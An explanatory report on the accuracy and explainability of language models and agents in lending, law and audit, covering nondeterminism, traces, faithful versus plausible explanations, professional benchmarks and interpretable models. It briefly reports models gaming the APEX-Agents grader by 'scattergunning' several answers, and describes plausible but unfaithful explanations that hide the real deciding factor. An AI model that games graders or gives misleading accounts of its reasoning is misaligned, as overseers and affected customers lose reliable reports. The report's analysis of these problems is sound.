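# Explainability and accuracy of generative and agentic AI in high-stakes business decisions

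## What do accuracy and explainability mean for generative and agentic AI?

Generative AI produces open-ended content such as text, code or analysis. In business it mostly means large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to write new text. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, choosing actions and using tools such as search, databases or payment systems. Businesses use both to draft, recommend and sometimes carry out decisions in lending, insurance, law and audit.

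Accuracy concerns whether an AI system's decision is right, and explainability concerns why the system produced it. In practice, a decision can easily have one without the other, so a system that gives good reasons may still have the wrong answer.

Accuracy and explainability matter most when the stakes are high. The stakes depend on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether someone has a duty to justify the result. A clumsy marketing email does little harm, and staff can send a correction. A family wrongly refused a mortgage can lose a house to another buyer, and the bank may owe them reasons. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, counts customer-facing work and underwriting among a financial firm's critical activities. Agents make errors harder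 to reverse. A loan officer can throw away a bad draft, but a payment that has left the bank is hard to get back.

### How a language model writes, and why it varies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation uses billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and contains no programmer-written rule such as "decline above 43%". Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer represents each token as a weighted sum over the tokens in the text and calculates new weights for each new text.

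The choice of token usually involves a random draw. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has written "The application should be" and at temperature 1 gives "declined" a probability of 70%, "referred" 25% and "approved" 5%. In a hundred runs, about five will continue with "approved". At temperature 0.5, the probability of "declined" rises to 88% and that of "approved" falls below 0.5%. At temperature 0, the software picks the most probable token instead of sampling.

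Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but on most commercial services it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to server load. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks.

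The company ran one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the engineers' better version.

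How much outputs vary between repeated runs depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation in two small models that are now old. At temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs among repeated runs was about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

These figures count different wordings, and a different wording can still express the same decision. Both of the Feynman answers, for example, are true. Consistent output can also be inaccurate, since a model that ranks a false token highest will repeat the same falsehood at temperature 0. The variation matters more for record-keeping, because a bank cannot count on regenerating last month's output from last month's input. The bank may not even be able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform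 release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October, can fail if they set one. The safe course is to store the output when the model first produces it.

### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only writes text. To make an agent, developers wrap it in software that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a harness. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is done, and a mistake in an early step can carry through all the later ones.

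The worked example from here on is an invented loan application. The applicant earns 5,000 a month and pays 2,300 a month on debts. The bank's policy caps debt payments at 43% of income. An agent prepares the case in ten steps, and a loan officer makes the decision.

1. Open the application and list the documents in it.
2. Read the payslips and extract the monthly income: 5,000.
3. Check that figure against the bank statements.
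4. Request the applicant's credit report.
5. Add up the monthly debt payments: 2,300.
6. Find the limit in the current lending policy: 43%.
7. Divide payments by income: 2,300 / 5,000 = 46%.
8. Compare the ratio with the limit and look for any exception in the policy that applies.
9. Choose a recommendation: decline.
10. Draft a memo to the loan officer with the recommendation and the reasons.

At this income the limit allows payments of 2,150, so the applicant is 150 over. No exception applies, so "decline" is the right answer under the policy.

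The record of such a run is called a trace, which OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines as the "end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". Anthropic's guide distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world once the agent has finished. A flight-booking agent may end its trace with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, if the agent in the loan case ends with a message that the memo is on file, someone still has to check the file to confirm it.

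A trace may also contain less than the definitions suggest. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 always does so, but Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that by default the service returns the reasoning blocks, and the short notes between tool calls, with their text empty. A bank that kept the default would have a log of every document the agent opened and every calculation it ran, but no record of why it took each step. The bank can change the setting, but it has to do so before the run that someone later asks about.

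### What counts as accurate

Accuracy is how often an output is right by a standard independent of the model, such as the source document, the ledger or an expert's answer. *AI RMF 1.0*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risk, similarly uses an international standard's definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true". It advises developers to pair any accuracy figure with a test set that resembles real use, and to count false positives and false negatives. For a lender, a false positive is approving someone who fails its lending policy, and a false negative is rejecting someone who meets it.

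This is straightforward for a credit score but harder for a memo. The memo in step 10 contains an income figure, a debt ratio, perhaps a summary of the applicant's employment history, and a recommendation. Anyone can check the income against a payslip and the ratio with a calculator. But two experienced lenders might disagree about whether the summary is fair, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a finding by Singapore's financial regulator that ready-made correct answers to test against are hard to find for some newer uses of generative AI. A claim that a system is "95% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. If each statement counts separately, a memo with nineteen correct statements and a wrong debt ratio scores 95%.

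### Why and how

Official bodies disagree about what explainability means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for *why* a model produced an output and "interpretability" for *how* it arrived there through its inner workings. NIST uses the terms in nearly the opposite way, with explainability covering "how" and interpretability covering "why", and its paper acknowledges the clash in a footnote. Researchers also differ, though the traditional usage that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe is close to NIST's.

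This could cause trouble in a contract. A bank that asks a supplier for "explainability" may want reasons for individual refusals but receive a description of the system's mechanisms. The wording may also change again, since the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress.

This report follows the institute's usage. Explainability is how far someone can tell a person why a system produced a given output. Interpretability is how far a person can understand the inner workings that produced it. The bank's 43% rule is interpretable because it is short enough to read and anyone can apply it by hand, which also makes it explainable. Nobody can follow the billions of parameters in the agent's language model by hand, and research on the inner workings of such models is at an early stage. Explanations of its outputs therefore mostly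 come from outside the mechanism or from the model's own text. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor asked whether a system has them may answer "yes, to a certain extent".

### Good reasons and right answers

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish decision accuracy, whether the system's judgment is correct, from explanation accuracy, whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgment. When discussing explanation accuracy, language model researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

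Three versions of the loan memo show how these properties combine.

In the first case, the agent writes only "Decline." The output is correct but unexplained. The loan officer can confirm this by calculating the ratio from the documents, but has no reason to give the applicant until then.

In the second, the agent swaps two digits at step 5 and records debt payments of 2,030. Its memo compares these payments with income of 5,000, reports a ratio of 40.6%, which is within the limit, and recommends approval. The explanation is clear, its arithmetic is correct, and it is faithful, because the misread figure did produce the recommendation. But the recommendation is wrong, and a reviewer could discover this only by checking the credit report.

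The third memo recommends declining and cites the ratio of 46%, but the deciding factor for the model was the applicant's neighbourhood. The decision is right under the policy and every sentence in the memo is true, yet the explanation is unfaithful. Reading the memo can't reveal this, so someone would have to change the facts and run the case again. If the agent still recommends declining at a ratio of 30%, with nothing else in the file to justify it, the ratio was not the deciding factor.

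The third memo is arguably the most dangerous. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The paper concludes that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Language models can easily produce such explanations because they are good at writing fluent, convincing text, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls their self-explanations plausible by default. It is hard to measure how often these explanations are also faithful, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary across tasks and models.

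### Who needs the explanation

Four people may need an explanation of the loan decision, and they need it for different purposes.

| Person | What they have to do | What they need in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| The employee who decides | Accept or overrule the recommendation, often within minutes | The two amounts, the documents they came from, and the policy clause |
| The affected customer | Understand the refusal, correct a mistake, or change something and reapply | The reason in plain words, tied to their own figures |
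| The auditor | Establish months later whether the bank followed its own procedure | The full trace, with the versions of the model and the policy in force that day |
| The supervisor | Judge whether the bank has the system under control across all applications | Test results, known weaknesses, and the name of whoever answers for errors |

The customer and the loan officer want a local explanation, which covers a single output. The supervisor is more interested in a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves in general, and the auditor needs some of each. Supervisors broadly expect firms to have a global explanation for the models that support their critical activities.

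One document will rarely serve all four. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding to a colleague in full technical detail and to friends and parents in a few sentences. The short version can be accurate even though it leaves things out. For the applicant, "your debt payments are 46% of your income and our limit is 43%" may well be enough, provided the ratio decided the case. The auditor needs the ten steps behind that sentence to check that it did.

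## How often are AI outputs wrong in professional work?

The best AI models of late 2026 fail between about an eighth and nearly three quarters of professional tasks, depending on the test. Most of that spread comes from differences in task difficulty and in what counts as a failure. Nearly all the published rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

### Legal research

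*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for documents relevant to the lawyer's question and a language model uses them to write an answer. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

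The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, so that they could not pick ones the tools got wrong, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. Ask Practical Law AI also left more than 60% of the questions without a complete answer, which partly explains its fairly low hallucination rate.

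The LexisNexis advertisement was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that another judge had decided.

These results are from spring 2024, and the tools have changed since. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI tested three newer legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers working without AI on about 200 legal research questions. The AI products scored about 80% for accuracy and the lawyers about 70%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test doesn't show how much their products have improved.

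Finding the law is also the easier part of the job. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training tasks for AI, publishes a leaderboard called *APEX Benchmarks*. It includes Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 tasks built by attorneys that require a model to produce finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. The top score in November 2026 was 27.4%.

### Financial analysis

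Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests AI agents on the work of a junior financial analyst. It succeeds an earlier test that Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025) described in *Finance Agent Benchmark*. The new version has 927 questions about public companies, each with a single correct answer. The agent gets six tools, including a search of US company filings and a calculator, and has two hours per question. Vals AI reports scores only on the 450 questions it keeps private, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers.

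A jury of three language models from different companies grades each answer against a list of checks specific to the question. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or figures without which the answer is useless. An answer that fails one scores zero; otherwise it earns partial credit. In June 2026 the best model scored 57.86%, and no model passed every check on more than 46% of questions. By October the top score with partial credit had risen to 65.4%, according to LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*, which tracks the leaderboard.

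Scores vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In June, the best models scored above 70% on summarising filings and on calculations from reported figures, but at most 23% on building financial models or comparing past takeovers, where each number depends on several earlier ones. The loan application from the previous section is closer to the easier tasks, since the agent mostly has to find figures and do one division.

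### Broad professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of office work across 44 occupations. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's version with a model's, without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's version won or tied.

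In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. A tie or a win doesn't mean the work was correct, because the professional's version may also contain mistakes. OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), instead gives an Elo rating, which ranks models against one another but doesn't show how often a model matches a professional.

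*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a more realistic setting. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a client project, producing an average of 166 files, including emails, spreadsheets and drafts. The agent then got tasks that the professionals expected to take an hour or two. One of the shortest was to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, taking the share price from one file and the earnings from another. Each task had about four true-or-false criteria written by experts, and the agent passed only if a judge model marked all of them as met. The judge's grades matched the experts' on 98.5% of the 747 criteria that both graded.

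The best agent passed 24.0% of these tasks in January 2026. In November the top score on Mercor's leaderboard was 84.2%. Part of that rise probably comes from changes to the test, which Mercor revised in September. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that clearer tasks raised scores overall. It also reports that when each model tried each task four times, none passed more than 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, although the leader at the time passed 68.6% on a single attempt. A firm that tries an agent once on each kind of task and likes the results may therefore overestimate how consistently the agent will succeed.

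*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved so much since then that this figure, now more than a year old, is useful mainly as a low starting point.

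Google's Gemini 4 Argon has recent scores on seven of these and similar tests. All come from Mercor's leaderboard except the Finance Agent score, which comes from LLM Reference.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Produce office work in 44 occupations | 85.9% |
| APEX-Agents | Complete banking, consulting and law tasks from project files | 82.4% |
| GDPval, new tasks written by Mercor | The same kinds of work | 76.4% |
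| APEX-Accounting | Work with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs | 71.5% |
| Finance Agent v2 | Answer analysts' questions from company filings | 65.4% |
| τ³-Banking | Handle bank customers' requests under 700 policy documents | 58.1% |
| Harvey LAB | Produce finished legal work | 27.4% |

APEX-Agents and Harvey LAB both include legal work, but the same model scores three times as high on one as on the other. Their scoring rules differ, so the table can't be read as a ranking of professions by difficulty. The gap also makes it hard to describe a model's accuracy with one number.

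### The kinds of error

The errors behind these scores fall into five groups, and a checker has to look in a different place for each.

- Invented facts. Westlaw's tool quoted a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In the loan case, the agent might cite a policy exception that the bank never wrote.
- Misread sources. The same tool reported that the Supreme Court had decided a question about loan collateral one way, when the court had decided the opposite. The misread debt figure of 2,030 in the previous section belongs here.
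- Wrong calculations. In one of Vals AI's examples, a small model found its way through a company valuation but ended with figures that were close to the right ones and too far off to earn credit.
- Omissions. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a real case. It left out that the court had struck the law down in that very case.
- Correct facts with a wrong conclusion. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on a real case that describes an earlier Supreme Court standard. The Supreme Court had overruled that standard in 2022.

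It can be hard to say whether a conclusion is wrong. Vals AI published a model's answer to the question of whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe one if they spend too small a share of premiums on care. The answer put the company as a whole above the thresholds, at 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, but included the caveat that some of Centene's local plans had paid rebates anyway. The grading checks required a plain "no" for both years, so the answer lost marks. The caveat was arguably justified, since insurers work out these rebates plan by plan and the answer cited a payout of $87.5 million in Missouri.

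Invented facts may not be the most common problem in AI work. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' reasons for preferring the human version, three of the four models they examined had lost mostly because they failed to follow the instructions, while GPT-5 had lost mostly over formatting. Other experts then rated how bad GPT-5's losing work was, and most often judged it usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of comparisons, so catastrophic work would have made up roughly 2% of its total output. A marketing department might tolerate that rate, but a lender with ten thousand applications a year would have to plan for about two hundred such cases if the rate carried over.

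### Why errors are hard to see

A junior analyst who is unsure of a figure tends to hedge, leave a gap or ask, and an experienced manager learns to spot these signs. A language model writes equally smooth prose whether it took the figure from a payslip or made it up. Magesh and colleagues consider a real citation with a false claim attached potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a quick search shows that an invented case doesn't exist. To catch a false claim attached to a real citation, a lawyer has to read the source and check whether it supports the claim.

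Longer answers have more room for mistakes and give the lawyer more to check. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

### Why models guess

Models also seem to guess more than they should. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to two causes.

The first is in early training, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn facts that follow patterns from many examples, but some facts, like a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. If the training text mentions a birthday only once, the model has little basis for telling the true date from a false one, even though it has learned well what a sentence about a birthday looks like. The researchers argue that if a fifth of birthdays appear just once, a model with only this training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper by Kalai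 and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), reached a similar conclusion even for models trained under ideal conditions.

The second cause is grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. Guessing then earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model that wants the highest score should always guess. Developers compete on these scores and tune their models to raise them. Kalai and colleagues propose that graders state a confidence threshold *t* and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average gain from guessing becomes

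$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right.

In the loan case, suppose a scanned payslip is too blurred to read and the agent's best guess at the income has a 30% chance of being right. Ordinary grading gives the guess 0.3 points on average and "I can't read this" zero, although a loan officer would much rather be told that the payslip is unreadable.

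The first half of the argument is about facts that a model recalls from memory, so it explains an invented court case better than a misread digit in a document the agent has open. The second half applies to both, and there is some practical evidence that grading shapes what models do. In July 2026 Mercor noticed that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". The judge checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a loan memo that gave the debt ratio as "46%, or 40.6% on the lower payment figure" would have passed. When they switched to a judge that gave such answers zero, some older models lost more than 20% of their score, even though the instructions included a warning, while newer models mostly lost nothing.

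*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that GPT-5.5 led an index of ten tests but was also more likely than its competitors to deliver wrong output confidently. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a later model, reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, down from 12.2% for the model before it. However, that test seems to cover claims about the model's own abilities rather than about a customer's file.

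### Two public failures

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by a law professor at his university. The book did not exist. Rudge went on to find as many as 20 errors, including references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

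In October the department published a corrected version, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may well be right, but the references were there to let readers check the reasoning, and for three months anyone who tried would have been looking for sources that did not exist. A reader who happened to know the professor's work found the errors, which Deloitte and the department had both missed.

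The best-known court case involving AI errors is Mata v. Avianca, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got these fake decisions from ChatGPT. He had checked whether one of them was real by asking ChatGPT, and the reply was yes. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted fake texts that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them $5,000.

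Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It passed 500 cases in November 2025 and has kept growing. Many involve people who represented themselves, but plenty involve lawyers. The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings use AI without trouble. It also overrepresents invented cases, because an opposing lawyer who looks one up will find that it doesn't exist, while a subtly wrong summary of a real case may go unnoticed.

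### From benchmark to firm

A bank choosing an agent for loan applications has good reason to expect worse results on its own files than on the benchmark.

Benchmark tasks are usually better explained than real ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their task instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. In APEX-Agents 1.1, some of the necessary information is in emails and chat messages. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched those messages in only about 15% of runs, although they did markedly better when they did. This would matter a great deal at a bank where much of the lending practice is recorded only in old emails.

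Scores on public tasks may also overstate how well models perform. Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, and the top five models on its list scored between 9 and 18 points lower on them than on the public ones. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models, deliberately or not, to the public tasks. Mercor sells training tasks to AI developers, so models could also be tuned to tasks similar to those in its own tests.

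Accuracy also depends on the setting. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared different sets of tools on the same tasks, including all 480 from the original APEX-Agents. Every model tested scored higher when it could type commands directly into the computer's operating system than when it had only ready-made application tools. Many banks would not allow that access, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT-5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 50% on a test of complex company documents that include scanned PDFs. The same model matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, but GDPval leaves out tasks that need personal data or a company's own software, and a loan application needs both.

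AI may also do better in practice than on benchmarks. People who write benchmarks want hard tasks, because easy ones can't be used to distinguish between models. The experts behind APEX-Agents could test leading models on their tasks while writing them and make adjustments. Ordinary loan applications aren't selected for difficulty. A bank can also narrow the AI's task, standardize the format of the documents and send unusual cases to a person.

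These effects work in opposite directions and nobody has measured their sizes for lending, so a benchmark is more useful for choosing which models to try than for predicting an error rate. To estimate that rate, the bank needs to test the agent on its own past applications. If the agent handles 200 of them without a mistake, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1.5%, because an agent with that error rate would get all 200 right only one time in twenty. This assumes that someone has established the right answer for each application and that future applicants resemble past ones.

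People often make mistakes in professional work too. The lawyers in Vals AI's research test scored about ten points below the AI products. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii found that audits turn up errors in roughly nine out of ten spreadsheets in real use. Benchmarks also contain human errors. Experts wrote the APEX-Agents tasks and reviewed them several times, but when new experts worked through 96 of the tasks, they helped the researchers find minor faults in 10% of them. The experts who graded GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so part of any model's "error rate" on that benchmark reflects differences of opinion.

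People still do some work better than AI. *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from AllMind, which sells AI research software, cites a test of complete investment reports in which professional analysts averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI systems averaged 2.31.

An agent and a bank's loan officers could have equal error rates and still pose different risks. Loan officers make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague or an annoyed customer often notices. An agent that misunderstands a clause in the lending policy may repeat the mistake for every applicant the clause affects, in memos that all read well. Comparing error rates is still worthwhile, but the bank would have to grade its loan officers on the same 200 files as the agent, and just as strictly.

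## Does explainability cost accuracy?

Explainability sometimes reduces accuracy, but people use "the trade-off" for four separate claims: that simple models predict worse than complex ones, that training a model to write answers that are easy to check makes the answers less accurate, that keeping a model's reasoning readable lowers its performance or takes more computing time, and that agents do worse when they have to follow a fixed procedure.

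Simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on tables of figures, but they can be more than 25 percentage points worse on free text. In a well-known 2024 experiment, training a model to give checkable answers reduced its accuracy. Readable reasoning seems to increase computing time more than it reduces accuracy, and the evidence on whether fixed procedures reduce accuracy is mixed.

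### Simple models on tables of figures

In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA published a call for research on explainable AI, with a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart was not based on data and its axes had no units. She calls it a myth that explainability must reduce accuracy. Her argument mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as income, age or number of missed payments. After such a table is cleaned and prepared, much simpler models usually predict about as well as neural networks and other complex models.

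One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 facts about a person, and its formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues wrote a program called CORELS that searches data for short lists of rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Everyone else is predicted not to be arrested. The rules wrongly predict an arrest, and wrongly predict no arrest, about as often as COMPAS does.

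The COMPAS comparison is weak evidence because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore more relevant to secrecy than to complexity. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

CORELS chooses the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

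$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The number λ sets how much a rule must reduce error to be added. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. It would leave out a rule that corrected 0.9% of decisions, so a lender with ten thousand applications a year could make 90 more wrong decisions in exchange for a shorter list. Even Rudin's own method can therefore trade a little accuracy for simplicity, although the lender can see the trade-off and choose its size.

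The closest example to the loan case is a 2018 contest run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered an additive model, in which each factor adds or subtracts points and the total is the score. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data, and the additive model won one of the contest's prizes.

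Rudin develops interpretable models and chose these examples, so they may not be typical. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models often take more work. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it. A bank could therefore easily build an interpretable model that is worse than it needed to be.

A simple model isn't always easier for people to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracy and people's understanding in two areas of public policy. Participants tried to predict a model's output and name its most important factor, and they rated how well they understood the model. The researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and black boxes could be as explainable to people as interpretable models, possibly because more information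 about a model confused some participants. A bank that gives up some accuracy for a simple model should check that its loan officers understand it better.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon effect, in which many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, where four characters give very different accounts of the same crime.

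Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within some small amount ε of the best. Loss is a measure of error, such as the share of loan applications a model gets wrong. If *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) is the loss of model *f* on the data and *f*\* is the best model, the set is

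$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Suppose the best model is wrong on 10% of past applications and ε is one percentage point. The Rashomon set then contains every model that is wrong on at most 11% of them.

If this set is large, it probably contains at least one simple model. To see why, suppose that a fraction *r* of all the models are in the set, and that *m* simple models are scattered among the rest at random. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is about

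$$1 - (1-r)^m$$

If 1% of models are in the set, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one of them is in it. Semenova and colleagues do a stricter calculation that also allows for random variation in the data. With 100,000 models in total, it requires 526 simple ones if 1% of models are in the set and 5,156 if 0.1% are.

Real fractions are far smaller than this. When Semenova and colleagues examined decision trees that sort cases using up to seven questions in a row, the fractions they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁹, so the random argument would need more than 10³⁹ simple models. They acknowledge that random scattering is artificial, and they prove a second result that doesn't assume it. If every good complex model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions, and if small differences in predictions cause only small differences in loss, then the set must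 also contain some simple models, and a larger set contains more of them.

The argument therefore depends on whether simple models can closely imitate complex ones on the given data, which is hard to check in advance. Semenova and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in 38 public tabular datasets. They ran five standard methods on each, from simple ones such as logistic regression to complex ones such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On the datasets with the largest Rashomon sets, all five methods scored within about five percentage points of one another.

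A bank can use this result by running several standard methods on its own records. If they all score about the same, a search for an interpretable model is likely to succeed. However, the study used an ε of five percentage points. A model within that margin could make up to 500 more mistakes than the best one in ten thousand applications, and few lenders would call the two equally accurate.

Noisy data may help explain why simple models so often do well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noisy data lead to larger Rashomon sets, and therefore to accurate simple models. Loan repayment is noisy because it depends partly on illness, divorce and redundancy, which no application form can predict, so a complex model has little extra to learn from the data.

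Two models in a large Rashomon set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant, so one might refuse a person whom the other would approve. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But the reason for an applicant's refusal then depends partly on which of these equally accurate models the bank happened to choose.

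### Why the argument is weaker for text

All of this assumes that someone has already turned the raw information into meaningful columns. In the loan case, the debt ratio is a column only because the agent extracted the figures from the documents. A scanned payslip or a letter explaining a gap in employment has no columns.

*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough measure of how much accuracy simple models lose on text. In one test, models classified film reviews as positive or negative. A decision tree that used only the frequency of individual words was right 66.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model further trained on the same reviews, was right 92.7% of the time. The tree wasn't easy to understand either. On other tasks, trees of this kind checked for words such as "our" and "any", from which a reader can learn almost nothing about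 why an email is spam.

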